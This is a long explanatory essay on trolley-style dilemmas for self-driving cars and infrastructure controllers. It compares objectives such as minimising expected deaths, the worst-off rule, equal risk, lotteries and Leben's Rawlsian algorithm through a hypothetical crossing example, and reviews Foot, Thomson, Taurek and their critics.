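# Trolley-style dilemmas for machines that control vehicles and infrastructure

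## What a choice between harms means for a machine

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop in time but can still steer straight on, left or right. Someone stands in each path and cannot get away. Turning the wheel would spare the person straight ahead but kill another. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for the death he caused, and answered that it certainly could not.

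Software now drives cars on public roads, opens floodgates, and cuts power to districts when a grid runs short. All of these systems could, at least in principle, face the kind of choice Kohler gave his driver. An unavoidable-harm case is one where every action open to the system, including doing nothing, harms or seriously endangers at least one person. A car that can still stop short of a pedestrian is not in such a case, nor is one that can steer into an empty parked van slowly enough to keep its occupants safe. The words "seriously endangers" make the definition wider than Kohler's puzzle by including situations where nobody is certain to be hurt, which is usually how things are on a real road.

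A chapter on ethics in *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), a handbook by Maurer, Gerdes, Lenz and colleagues, argues that once automated cars leave limited highway settings, braking or giving control back to a human, which many people suggest first, will not always be enough. For example, slamming on the brakes on a wet road, or with another car close behind, can be more dangerous than steering around an obstacle. Handing back control is now the weaker of the two suggestions, since a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over.

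The trolley problem is the best-known puzzle of this kind, but it was devised for a different purpose. In 1967 the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot, in an article about abortion, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can either stay on a track with five men on it or steer onto a track with one. About a decade later the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name, moved the choice from the driver to a bystander at a switch, and compared it with pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people accept the switch and reject the push, though one person dies and five live in both cases. The trolley problem is to explain why. Foot and Thomson took the verdicts on their cases more or less as given and looked for a principle that would explain them, so an engineer who programs "turn the trolley" into a car is relying on a verdict that the debate assumed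 and did not establish.

### How a controller picks an action

The controller is the software that chooses a machine's next physical action, such as how hard a car brakes and how far its wheels turn. A textbook controller repeats a loop of sensing, predicting, listing possible actions, scoring them and acting.

Sensing alone takes a lot of equipment. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, fits its cars with lidar, which uses laser pulses to build a three-dimensional map and detect objects more than 300 metres away. Infobae's *Waymo cerró un préstamo de USD 5.000 millones para expandir su servicio* (2026) lists the other sensors: dozens of cameras that see all around the car, radar that copes with rain and fog, and microphones that locate sirens. The cars drive without a human at the wheel only in areas the company has already mapped.

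The software uses these data to estimate where each car, cyclist and pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures, each with a probability. It then draws up candidate manoeuvres, such as braking in lane or braking while easing left, and scores each one. The car carries out the first fraction of a second of the best-scoring manoeuvre, then repeats the process with fresh sensor data.

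Because the loop repeats many times a second, there is rarely a single moment of decision like the one in Kohler's puzzle. At ten cycles a second, a car that detects trouble two seconds before impact makes the choice twenty times. Some manoeuvres available on the first pass are no longer possible by the tenth. The options left at the end depend partly on the speed and lane position the controller set before it detected trouble.

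Martin Randelhoff, who writes on the future of transport, expects that when a collision is unavoidable, automated vehicles will calculate the best angle and speed of impact far better than a human could. This is a plausible forecast about computing power. But which impact is "best" depends on criteria that, as he notes, are put into the vehicle's computer in advance.

A controller compares its options using an objective, the quantity it is programmed to minimise or maximise. Engineers also call this a cost function. A typical one adds up weighted penalties for possible injuries, harsh braking, leaving the lane and delay. On an uneventful trip, the injury penalties hardly differ between manoeuvres, so most choices depend on comfort and progress. The injury weights might not visibly affect the vehicle's behaviour for months.

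A hard limit, by contrast, is a condition an action must meet before the controller applies the objective. Engineers who want to keep the car off the pavement could attach a large penalty to mounting it, but a large enough danger elsewhere could outweigh the penalty. With a hard limit, the controller discards every manoeuvre that crosses the kerb, whatever its other merits. If Kohler's car had the hard limit "never strike a person", the controller would discard all three paths. The car would still do something, and what it did would depend on the instruction the engineers wrote for cases where no path is allowed. So a limit that hardly anyone would object to still doesn't settle what the car should do when harm is unavoidable.

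Penalties for injury require a measure of danger, usually risk to a person, which is the probability that the person is harmed multiplied by the severity of the harm.

risk to a person = probability of harm × severity of harm

On a severity scale from 0 for unhurt to 1 for dead, a pedestrian with a 20% chance of an injury rated 0.5 bears a risk of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A cyclist with a 10% chance of dying bears the same risk, 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The two risks are equal only because somebody decided that the pedestrian's injury is half as bad as death, a rating that does not come from any sensor.

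Some controllers have no such list of options and scores to inspect. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" that learns from video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Such systems generally take in camera images and output driving commands. The engineers still choose an objective, but they apply it during training, for instance by rewarding a close match to what human drivers did. How the car behaves in a rare emergency then depends on what the training examples contained, and may be hard to predict. The loop is an idealisation for these systems, though it still helps in interpreting the car's behaviour.

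The same description fits infrastructure reasonably well. A floodgate controller reads water levels, predicts inflow, compares gate settings and applies one. Its cycle can last minutes or hours, which may leave a human operator time to step in.

### Where a machine's choice differs from a driver's

Kohler's driver has perhaps a second and no plan, while the engineers behind a controller have months to decide how it should respond. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) writes in *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("Death by Algorithm") that automated driving makes it possible for the first time to regulate the course of a dilemma accident beforehand. Until now, people have mostly had to accept as fate whatever a startled driver did.

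A company that can write a rule in advance can't really avoid having one. Even if its engineers never think about Kohler's puzzle, their car will still brake in its lane or swerve, because the general-purpose software produces some output in every situation. *Autonomes Fahren* considers two ways of declining to pick a victim when a car will hit two people if it holds its course and one if it swerves to either side. The car could refuse to swerve, but then it would hit two people instead of one, and the chapter strengthens this objection by raising the number straight ahead to 10 or 100. Or the car could choose a side at random, but the chapter objects that chance would then decide even when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. This second objection seems weaker, since it assumes that a car ought to act on those reasons. If the people on either side differ only in ways that nobody should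 weigh, a lottery might be the fairest rule available, though it would still be a rule that someone had to program.

Every car running the same software also follows the same rule, whereas a human driver's split-second reaction is that driver's alone. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported at the end of October that Waymo operates in 15 US cities. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulator data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. The Chinese company Baidu (2026) reports 30 cities and more than 390 million autonomous kilometres for its Apollo Go service, which is still testing in London and Hong Kong.

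At that scale, events that are rare for an individual can happen regularly. If, for illustration, one ride in ten million ended in an unavoidable-harm case, almost no passenger would ever see one, but the Californian fleet, at September's pace, would meet one about every 28 weeks. It would treat each case according to the same instructions. A small bias in those instructions, say towards protecting the people inside the car, would therefore be a policy that repeatedly affected who was harmed, rather than one driver's reflex.

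The controller also has to work with probabilities, whereas Kohler stipulated that people would die. It has to compare, say, a 5% chance of killing one person with a 30% chance of injuring another, and its estimates can be badly wrong. Image-recognition software has mistaken a green apple for an iPod because the apple had a label with the word "iPod" on it. Counting the people in each possible path is much easier than predicting which of them would survive an impact, so a rule that depends on predicting survival is harder to apply than one that depends on the count.

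Most of us would forgive a terrified driver a bad swerve, and criminal law can be similarly lenient towards people in acute distress. An engineer writing a vehicle's rule at a desk is not in that state. She can run the case in simulation, show it to colleagues and change her mind. If the rule turns out to be indefensible, the company that shipped it can't plead shock. The software doesn't panic either, so any fault in its decision comes from the rule or the data that went into it.

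### Blame afterwards and rules beforehand

Kohler's question was about punishment, and so was a later puzzle by another German criminal lawyer, Hans Welzel. In Welzel's 1951 version, a runaway freight car is heading for a standing passenger train. A railway official diverts the car onto a siding, where it kills three workers, as he expected. Welzel held that the official was not culpable.

A verdict that the official did nothing culpable does not show that a car should be programmed to do what he did. Kohler's driver escapes punishment whether he turns left, turns right or drives straight on, so the verdict does not provide the reason an engineer needs to choose one over the others. A court can decline to condemn one frightened man without endorsing his choice as a pattern for thousands of cars.

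Another difference is that the person writing the rule, unlike the court, doesn't know who will be where. After Welzel's crash, the dead workers are identifiable, and each has a strong complaint, because he was safe until somebody turned the freight car towards him. Before any journey begins, nobody is on the siding yet, and a rule that lowers every road user's chance of dying could be in everyone's interest, including that of a person it later kills. This is a good argument only if the rule lowers the risk for every road user. If it makes passengers safer and pedestrians slightly worse off, the pedestrians have no reason to welcome it in advance, and the appeal to common interest fails for them.

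Liane Wörner, a criminal lawyer at Konstanz, rejects the idea that programming calls for new legal doctrine. She argues that the programmer remains a *Weichensteller 4.0*, an updated version of the railway official who switches the points. She also doesn't think the notion of permitted risk, which lets people lawfully do useful but dangerous things, resolves the dilemma. Her argument is strong on the programmer's own liability. If someone foresees that a line of code will send a car at a bystander, it isn't obvious that foreseeing it a year ahead makes the act less culpable. But her conclusion concerns what existing criminal law implies for the programmer. A legislature would still have to decide what rule all cars should follow and whether programmers who comply should be liable at all.

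A driver asked why he turned left may honestly have no answer, but a company that writes the rule in advance can be expected to give its reasons. *Autonomes Fahren* allows that a dilemma may have several acceptable answers, and emphasizes how well a company can defend the one it picked. It therefore urges the industry to debate and explain the reasoning behind life-or-death algorithms before they are needed.

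## How the programmed objective decides who is hurt

The crossing example used from here on is hypothetical, and its numbers do not come from crash data. It shows how much a car's behaviour depends on its objective when everything else stays the same. An automated car with one occupant rounds a bend and cannot stop before reaching two pedestrians on a crossing. A cyclist is riding to its left, and a concrete barrier runs along the right side of the road. The controller can brake in lane, swerve left into the cyclist's path or swerve right into the barrier. The table gives each person's probability of dying.

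| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Cyclist | Occupant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Swerve left | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Swerve right into the barrier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The example leaves out nonfatal injuries to keep the arithmetic short, so each figure is also that person's risk. It also assumes the controller's estimates are correct.

Suppose the engineers tell the controller to minimise expected deaths, the sum of everyone's probability of dying. For braking, that sum is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.61. If they give it the worst-off rule instead, the controller notes the highest individual risk under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre where that figure is lowest. Or they could aim to make the risks as equal as possible, for which they need a measure of inequality. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory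 Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the average gap between two people's risks:

mean gap = sum of the differences in risk over all pairs of people ÷ number of pairs

The four people form six pairs. When the car brakes, the two pedestrians face the same risk. Each pedestrian's risk differs from the cyclist's by 0.30 and from the occupant's by 0.29, and the occupant's differs from the cyclist's by 0.01. The differences for all six pairs add up to 1.19, so the average is 0.198.

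| Objective | Brake in lane | Swerve left | Barrier | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected deaths | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.40 | Hits the barrier |
| Lowest highest individual risk (worst-off rule) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Brakes in lane |
| Lowest mean gap (equal risk) | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.200 | Brakes in lane, narrowly |

The sensors, predictions and available manoeuvres are the same in every row, but each pedestrian faces a 30% risk of death if the car follows the worst-off rule or equalises risk, and no risk if it minimises expected deaths. None of these objectives sends the car towards the cyclist, partly because the right-hand side is clear. If a parked lorry blocked that side, a car minimising expected deaths would swerve left towards the cyclist, since that gives 0.52 expected deaths against 0.61 for braking. The other two cars would still brake.

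The disagreement also depends on how dangerous the barrier is. If hitting it posed less than a 30% risk to the occupant, all three objectives would send the car into it. Between 30% and 52%, minimising expected deaths and the worst-off rule lead to different manoeuvres. Above 52%, a car minimising expected deaths swerves left, so the cyclist bears a risk that the occupant would have borne in a sturdier car.

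Equal risk is the easiest of these objectives to reject, at least on its own. Braking scores slightly better than the barrier only because it puts the occupant at a 1% risk. If braking were perfectly safe for the occupant, its mean gap would rise to 0.200, the same as the barrier's, even though nobody would be worse off. Endangering the occupant further would improve the score, and a manoeuvre certain to kill all four people would have a perfect score of zero. The result also depends on who is counted. If the count included a bystander on the pavement who is safe whatever the car does, the mean gap would be 0.180 for braking and 0.160 for the barrier, so the car would hit the barrier instead. It's hard to see why a safe bystander should change the choice.

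Geisslinger and colleagues include the gap as one of several weighted objectives, to stop a low total from hiding an exceptionally high risk for one person. The worst-off rule does this more directly. But their version of that rule minimises the greatest harm that could occur, however improbable. Since every manoeuvre at the crossing could kill somebody, it would rank all three equal.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's place

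The usual defence of minimising expected deaths is the appeal to common interest before anyone knows who will be where. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. When people choose the rule, nobody knows which place they will occupy in a future unavoidable-harm case.
2. Each person is as likely to end up in any one place as in any other.
3. A person's own probability of dying in such a case is then the expected deaths divided by the number of people in it.
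4. Everyone wants that probability to be as low as possible.
5. If everyone has the same self-interested reason to accept a rule beforehand, the rule is fair even to the people it later kills.

Machines should minimise expected deaths. At the crossing, someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people has a 15.3% chance of dying if the car brakes, 13% if it swerves left and 10% if it hits the barrier.

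The division in the third step is arithmetic, and few people would object to wanting to stay alive. Most of the difficulty comes from the assumption of equal chances. John Taurek, a philosopher who rejected counting lives altogether, discusses this assumption in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines a volcanic island whose inhabitants jointly own the only evacuation ship. When the volcano erupts, a large crowd is waiting at the north end and a handful of people at the south. Taurek says that if the islanders hadn't known in advance where they would be, they could all have agreed to send the ship to the larger group, since this policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. The people left behind needn't concede that their lives are worth less.

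But suppose some islanders live in the south and know that the larger group will always be in the north. They would pay as much for the ship as anyone else and get less from it. Taurek thinks they could reasonably insist on an equal share of its benefits or a lower premium. He dismisses the northerners' reply that it would be morally better if the larger group survived.

On roads, too, the policy with the fewest expected deaths can be worse for some people. Take a commuter who expects to be inside the car as often as on the crossing. If cars in this situation hit the barrier, her risk of dying is half of 0.40, or 20%. If they brake, it is half of 0.30 plus half of 0.01, or 15.5%. Braking is safer for her, even though it causes more expected deaths overall. Hitting the barrier is in a person's interest only if they are on the crossing at least 1.3 times as often as in the car. The average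 person in the example meets that condition, because there are two pedestrians for every occupant. Someone who can't afford a car also meets it easily, but someone who drives everywhere does not.

A defender of the rule could ask the commuter to ignore what she knows about her own habits. That is reasonable to ask of a citizen helping to write a traffic law, but it asks her to be impartial, so nobody can then tell her that the rule was in her interest all along. The defender could also answer that gains and losses even out over many public policies, so that a person who loses from this one will win from another. Taurek considers this in a footnote and despairs of finding a clear argument in it. Or the defender could point out that she is still safer than she was among human drivers, which may be true and may be enough to make her accept the rule. Taurek's southerners might also pay for the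 ship because it's the best deal open to them, without thinking that the deal gives their interests equal weight.

So the argument weakens as people's exposure diverges, and how far it diverges is something travel surveys could measure.

### Taurek's case against counting

Taurek would go much further than the southerners. He borrows a case from Philippa Foot in which someone owns a small supply of a life-saving drug. Five strangers each need a fifth of it, and a sixth person, David, needs all of it. Most people think the owner ought to save the five, other things being equal, but Taurek denies this.

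Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. He thinks David could keep it without wronging any of the five others, since none of them has a claim on it. If David may prefer his own survival, then a different owner who cares about David may give it to him. But a real obligation to save the five wouldn't disappear just because the owner liked David, so Taurek concludes that there was never such an obligation.

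Derek Parfit thought the step from David to the owner was the weak point. His *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) restates the reasoning with two strangers, X, who will lose his life, and Y, who will lose an arm. On this reasoning, Y could permissibly save his own arm if the choice were his, and what we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do, so it can't be true that we ought to save X's life. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and Y could give us a duty that Y lacks. An obvious candidate is that the arm is Y's own. We let people favour themselves in ways we'd never accept from an official deciding between them.

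A controller has no arm or friends of its own to save, so this part of Taurek's case gives little guidance for programming it. Taurek treats the captain of the evacuation ship differently from a private person who owns a drug. The ship belongs to everyone, and the captain would breach his duty if he fetched his friends first. A car on a public road seems more like the ship than the drug, though a buyer who expects the car to protect its occupant first would disagree.

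His other argument does apply to machines. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five stands to lose one life, as David does, and nobody will suffer a loss five times as great. Taurek thinks that adding the losses together treats people like valuable objects, of which it makes sense to rescue five from a fire rather than one. In support, he argues that if you could spare each of a crowd of strangers a minor pain by accepting a severe one yourself, none of them could give you a good reason to do so, and he finds it contemptible for them to appeal to their combined suffering.

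Many people would agree with Taurek about pain, since a hundred people's mild headaches never give anyone a migraine. Small risks of death are different. If a hundred people each face a 1% risk of death, on average one of them dies, and that person loses as much as anybody could. A controller that adds up these risks is estimating how many individuals will suffer the loss Taurek cares about, so it doesn't have to treat the group as a sufferer. Taurek would reply that the number is still irrelevant, and he says he would flip a coin even between saving one person and saving fifty. The dispute is therefore about whether a second death gives a rescuer any further reason to act.

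### Comparing claims one pair at a time

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to show that a rescuer should save the larger group, without adding up people's claims. Suppose a rescuer can save either David or one stranger. Their claims are equally strong and balance each other, so a coin toss would be fair. Now suppose a second stranger is with the first. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, the second stranger can complain that the rescuer is acting as if he weren't there. No claim on David's side balances his, so it should break the tie, and the rescuer should save the two strangers.

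This argument is attractive because the second stranger complains only on his own behalf. But Taurek can reply that the coin toss does take account of him, since it gives him a 50% chance of rescue, the same as David and each of the others. To show that this isn't enough, one has to assume that the second stranger's presence should improve the chances of the stranger next to him, which is close to what Taurek denies.

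The tie-break also applies only when the largest individual stakes on each side are equal. At the crossing, steering into the barrier instead of braking would raise the occupant's risk by 0.39 and lower each pedestrian's by 0.30. Neither pedestrian has as much at stake as the occupant, so there is no tie for the second pedestrian to break, and the car brakes. The same method ranks braking above swerving left, because the cyclist would lose more than either pedestrian would gain. It also ranks the barrier above swerving left, so its order here is the same as the worst-off rule's.

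An objective that favours whoever has the biggest individual claim can fail to rank outcomes from best to worst. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) discusses an outcome in which Tom, Dick and Harriet have 1, 2 and 3 units of wellbeing, and another in which they have 3, 1 and 2. An impartial observer would naturally call these equally good, because the same amounts have only changed hands. But moving from the first to the second gives Tom two units and takes one from each of the others, so Tom has the biggest claim and the second outcome counts as better. Rotating the amounts again, to 2, 3 and 1, counts as better still, because Dick now gains two units and the others lose one each. A third rotation counts as another improvement, because Harriet gains the most, but it restores the original outcome.

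This would be a defect in a controller. If the risks of three manoeuvres rotated in the same way, a program that kept comparing its current plan with one alternative could keep switching among them until the car crashed. Expected deaths and the worst-off rule both give each manoeuvre a single score, so neither can produce a cycle.

### Drawing lots

Taurek suggests the coin toss as the best way of showing equal concern for everyone. With five people on one side and David on the other, each of the six has a 50% chance of surviving, and on average three die. If the rescuer saves the five, one dies. A weighted lottery, which Ben Saunders defended in 2009, is a compromise that gives the larger group better odds. In its proportional form, the five would win five times out of six, and on average about 1.7 people would die. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, holds that numbers matter,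 but that it doesn't follow that we should always save the greater number.

Suppose the car in the crossing example draws lots so that it brakes with probability 43.6%, swerves left with probability 26.1% and hits the barrier with probability 30.3%. Before the draw, everyone has the same probability of dying, about 13.1%, so the mean gap falls to zero. Under braking, the manoeuvre chosen by the worst-off rule, the highest individual risk was much higher, at 30%. Anyone who favours the worst-off rule or equal risk, and is willing to count risks from before the draw, should therefore prefer the lottery to every fixed manoeuvre.

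I suspect few of them would want the lottery. In about a quarter of cases the car would swerve at the cyclist, which none of the three objectives would have it do. Expected deaths would be 0.52, against 0.40 for always hitting the barrier, or roughly one extra death in every eight such cases. After the draw, somebody still faces a risk of 30% or more, and its fairness may be little comfort to them. Chance has usually already helped determine who was on the crossing and who was in the car, and where it has done so fairly, a second draw adds little. The lottery offers more to people who are always in the exposed place, like Taurek's southerners, but helping them this way means more expected deaths.

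The case for choosing at random is much stronger when the options are truly tied, since a random choice between two cyclists in equal danger causes no additional deaths. The controller would have to make the random choice once and keep to it, because choosing again on every pass through its control loop could make the car weave between the cyclists.

### Leben's collision algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben has made the most detailed proposal for putting the worst-off rule into a car. He published it in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) and expanded it in *Ethics for Robots* (2019). He takes the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. Rawls thought they would protect themselves by making the worst position as good as possible.

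*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) sets out Leben's procedure. The controller lists the people involved and the actions open to it, and estimates each person's probability of survival under each action. It then goes through three steps:

1. For each action, find the lowest survival probability that anyone would have.
2. Choose the action for which this lowest figure is highest.
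3. If several actions tie, set aside the tied figure in each and compare the next lowest, repeating until one action wins. If nothing separates them, choose at random.

At the crossing, the lowest survival probabilities are 0.70 for braking, 0.50 for swerving left and 0.60 for hitting the barrier, so the car brakes and the controller never reaches the third step. If the barrier were slightly softer and also gave the occupant a 0.70 chance, braking and hitting the barrier would tie, and the controller would set aside one 0.70 from each. Braking would still leave another pedestrian at 0.70, while the barrier would leave everyone else safe, so the car would hit the barrier. The number of people at risk therefore affects the choice only when the worst risks are exactly equal.

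The worked example in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* shows how many more deaths this can cause. Four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car slows down in its lane, it hits them and each has a 5% chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 1% chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99% chance. The algorithm chooses the option with the higher minimum chance of survival, so the car hits the pedestrians. Expected deaths are 3.81 if the car slows down and 1.03 if it swerves, so raising the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points adds nearly three expected deaths. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would hit the wall instead.

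Leben answers the complaint that this is counterintuitive by arguing that it would look less strange to somebody who truly didn't know which person they would be. He also argues that every moral rule has odd results if a machine applies it consistently. That is true, but some results are much odder than others, and this algorithm would still hit all the pedestrians if there were a hundred in the road.

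Leben's first reply depends on what the people behind the veil know. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they should treat themselves as equally likely to be anyone and choose the highest average payoff, which for car crashes means minimising expected deaths. Leben agrees that this follows if they know how many people are in each position, so he adopts what Rawls called a thick veil, which hides those numbers as well. People behind it know that somebody will be badly off, but not whether this is one person or five million. Because they can't work out their odds, they choose cautiously.

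I don't think the thick veil suits a car. The veil is meant to remove bias, and knowing that there are four pedestrians and one passenger doesn't tell anyone which of the five they will be. The controller also needs a list of the people to run Leben's procedure, so it already has the count. Leben also argues, independently of the veil, that maximin, the usual name for the worst-off rule, leads self-interested players to cooperate in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He treats morality as a solution to such problems. But the people at the crossing have nothing left to cooperate about, and a rule that keeps bargains stable isn't necessarily the right one for distributing danger.

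Geoff Keeling raises a related difficulty in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Rawls's theory distributes primary goods, the things everyone needs whatever else they want. Survival is one of them, but it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is. The people in Leben's version of the theory are choosing between gambles, so their caution looks selective. They weigh a 5% chance of survival against a 1% chance, yet they refuse to consider the chance of being a pedestrian rather than the passenger, though both probabilities affect whether they live.

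Keeling also relies on the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational choice under risk. On this assumption, roughly, a gamble between a good outcome and a terrible one is better than a certain middling outcome if the chance of the terrible one is small enough. Most of us would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to avoid losing a leg. A strict follower of maximin would give up the leg, because the worst result of the gamble is death. Leben can't easily reject the assumption, since he accepts expected value as the right rule for a self-interested chooser who knows the odds. His defence therefore depends on the claim that choosers behind a thick veil have no probabilities to weigh.

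Keeling also notes that the full procedure, with its repeated tie-breaking, saves the greater number when many people face the same certain death as one. This is probably the right result, but a tiny change in risk can still reverse the procedure's choice. At the crossing, the car hits the barrier if the occupant's risk there is 30% and brakes if it is 31%, although expected deaths are then 0.31 for the barrier and 0.61 for braking. No controller can estimate a person's chance of surviving a crash to within one percentage point. Minimising expected deaths also has switching points, but the totals are nearly equal there, so a small error adds little to expected deaths.

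Another objection is that the algorithm steers cars towards careful people. If a car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Leben rightly says that nobody will give up their helmet for this reason, because ordinary crashes are vastly more common than dilemmas. He is less convincing on fairness. He says that the car isn't targeting anyone, and that the rule is fair by definition if people behind the veil would choose it, but his critics dispute that they would. The objection applies just as much to minimising expected deaths, so it gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

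Leben also predicts that over millions of interactions a car that minimises total harm will have fewer collisions, while one that follows his rule might have fewer fatal ones. He proposes testing this with simulations. The prediction is hard to reconcile with his own measure of harm, which is based on the probability of death. If those probabilities are estimated correctly, a car that minimises their sum also minimises expected deaths in every case it meets. His rule could lead to fewer fatal collisions only if the estimates were badly wrong, if the car's choices changed which later cases arose, or if a crash that killed four people counted as one fatal collision.

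Minimising expected deaths therefore seems the better default of the two, leaving aside whether the law lets anyone offset lives this way. The commuter and others who know they are more exposed than average still have a fair complaint. The worst-off rule doesn't resolve it, because that rule protects whoever is in most danger in a single case, not the people in most danger over a year. At the crossing, it moves the risk from the occupant to the pedestrians, who may include people who walk everywhere because they have no car.

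Under both rules, a person's risk also counts the same however it arises. Leben partly departs from this by measuring each person's loss against their situation before the machine acted. If "before" means a few seconds earlier, when everyone was safe, the result at the crossing is the same. But if it means the course the car is already on, with its brakes applied, then continuing to brake makes nobody worse off, while swerving left gives the cyclist a loss of 0.50 and hitting the barrier gives the occupant a loss of 0.39. A car programmed to minimise the largest loss would then never leave its lane, however many pedestrians were in it.

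## Killing, letting die and redirecting a threat

Many people think that how a risk arises matters as well as its size, since it seems worse to steer danger towards someone who was safe than to fail to steer it away from someone already in its path. Philosophers use trolley cases to investigate when that is true, by changing one feature of a story at a time.

### The judge and the tram driver

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared her tram driver with a judge. A mob will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, but the judge could satisfy the mob by framing and executing an innocent man. One man dies and five people live in both cases, yet the driver should steer towards the man who is alone, and most of us are appalled by the judge's plan. The corruption of justice doesn't fully explain the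 difference, because it is just as horrifying if a private person kills the man and passes him off as the criminal.

One possible explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm intended as a means is not. The driver foresees a death, but his plan doesn't depend on it. If the man on the track escaped by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver would have no reason to kill him. The judge's plan does depend on a death, so if the hanging failed, he would have to bring one about some other way.

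Foot once found this conclusive, but she changed her mind. One difficulty is telling a means from a side effect. She imagines cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit, which they could clear with a stick of dynamite. It would be ridiculous for them to claim that they only meant to clear the exit and foresaw his death as a side effect. His death is too closely connected to the blast for that, but it's hard to say how close the connection has to be.

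The doctrine also seems to give the wrong answer in another of her cases. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who can't be moved. The doctors may not make the gas, even though his death would be purely a side effect and would not help them save the five.

Foot's own explanation is that people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver has only negative duties to weigh, because he will run somebody over on either track, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the hospital would injure one person to help others. Foot thinks even a very strict duty to help doesn't normally justify this, since a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children. She leaves open whether saving enough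 lives could outweigh the duty not to injure.

### The bystander, the footbridge and the loop

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes a case that challenges Foot's explanation. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, whereas if he throws the switch, he kills one person. The duties Foot describes therefore seem to forbid throwing the switch, but Thomson thought he was allowed to do it.

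Double effect can explain why a bystander may divert a trolley away from five people onto a side track where it will kill one workman, but may not push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it. Thomson considers testing whether someone is being used by asking if the plan would still work had that person vanished just beforehand. The bystander could still save the five if the workman vanished, but without the heavy man, the person on the footbridge would have nothing to stop the trolley with.

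Thomson then extends the side track so that it loops back towards the five. The trolley would reach them from the other direction if the workman's large body didn't stop it. Turning the trolley now saves the five only because it hits him, so it fails the test. Thomson can't believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference, and concludes that the bystander may still turn the trolley. If she is right, using someone's body as a means can't be what makes the push wrong.

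In her first paper on these cases, in 1976, Thomson proposed that it matters whether an agent redistributes a danger by acting on the danger or on a person. Her 1985 account develops this into two conditions. The agent must take something that already threatens the larger group and make it threaten fewer people instead, and the means of doing so must not themselves infringe an important right of those fewer people. She calls the permission to act under these conditions a "distributive exemption".

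Under the condition about rights, a bystander who throws the switch does the workman no wrong if the trolley miraculously misses him, but someone who shoves a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. The condition about existing threats explains Thomson's judgments about the hospital. If lethal fumes from the building next door are drifting towards five patients, she thinks we may deflect them towards one, but she thinks we may not release new fumes to stop a ceiling from falling on the five.

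| Case | Double effect | Negative and positive duties | Distributive exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver turns | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Judge frames a man | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Hospital makes the gas | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Bystander throws the switch | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Push from the footbridge | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Bystander uses the loop track | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |

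Thomson designed the exemption to match her verdicts, so its match with them in every row is less impressive than it looks. She admitted that it wasn't clear to her why there should be an exemption only for existing threats.

It can also be hard to say where one threat ends and another begins. Suppose a driverless bus brakes hard for two pedestrians and throws a standing passenger against a pole. The exemption covers the braking if the moving bus is the threat to everyone, but not if the fall is a new threat. Thomson accepted borderline cases like this, and thought it enough if we were equally unsure of our verdicts in them. But whether a bus may brake for pedestrians doesn't seem to depend on how we count threats.

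Her condition about rights has borderline cases too. In one, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused spur and guaranteed hospital patients that no trolley will ever be turned onto it. Thomson thought the mayor clearly couldn't turn a trolley onto a patient eating lunch there, even to save five track workers, and was surprised that some people disagreed. Roads come with many similar assurances. A city that builds a pavement implicitly assures people that cars will stay off it, so the permission to throw the switch doesn't obviously extend to a car that mounts the kerb.

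### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. She gave him a third option, which was to turn the trolley onto himself. The argument, which Oxford University Press summarises in a study guide, goes roughly as follows:

1. The bystander isn't morally required to give up his own life for the five.
2. If he isn't willing to pay that price himself, he can't decently make the workman pay it.
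3. So when all three options are open, he may not turn the trolley onto the workman.
4. Taking away the option of sacrificing himself doesn't make it any more acceptable to sacrifice the workman.

The bystander with only two options must therefore leave the switch alone. Neither he nor a surgeon who needs organs may kill one person to save five, so there is no need to explain why only the bystander may.

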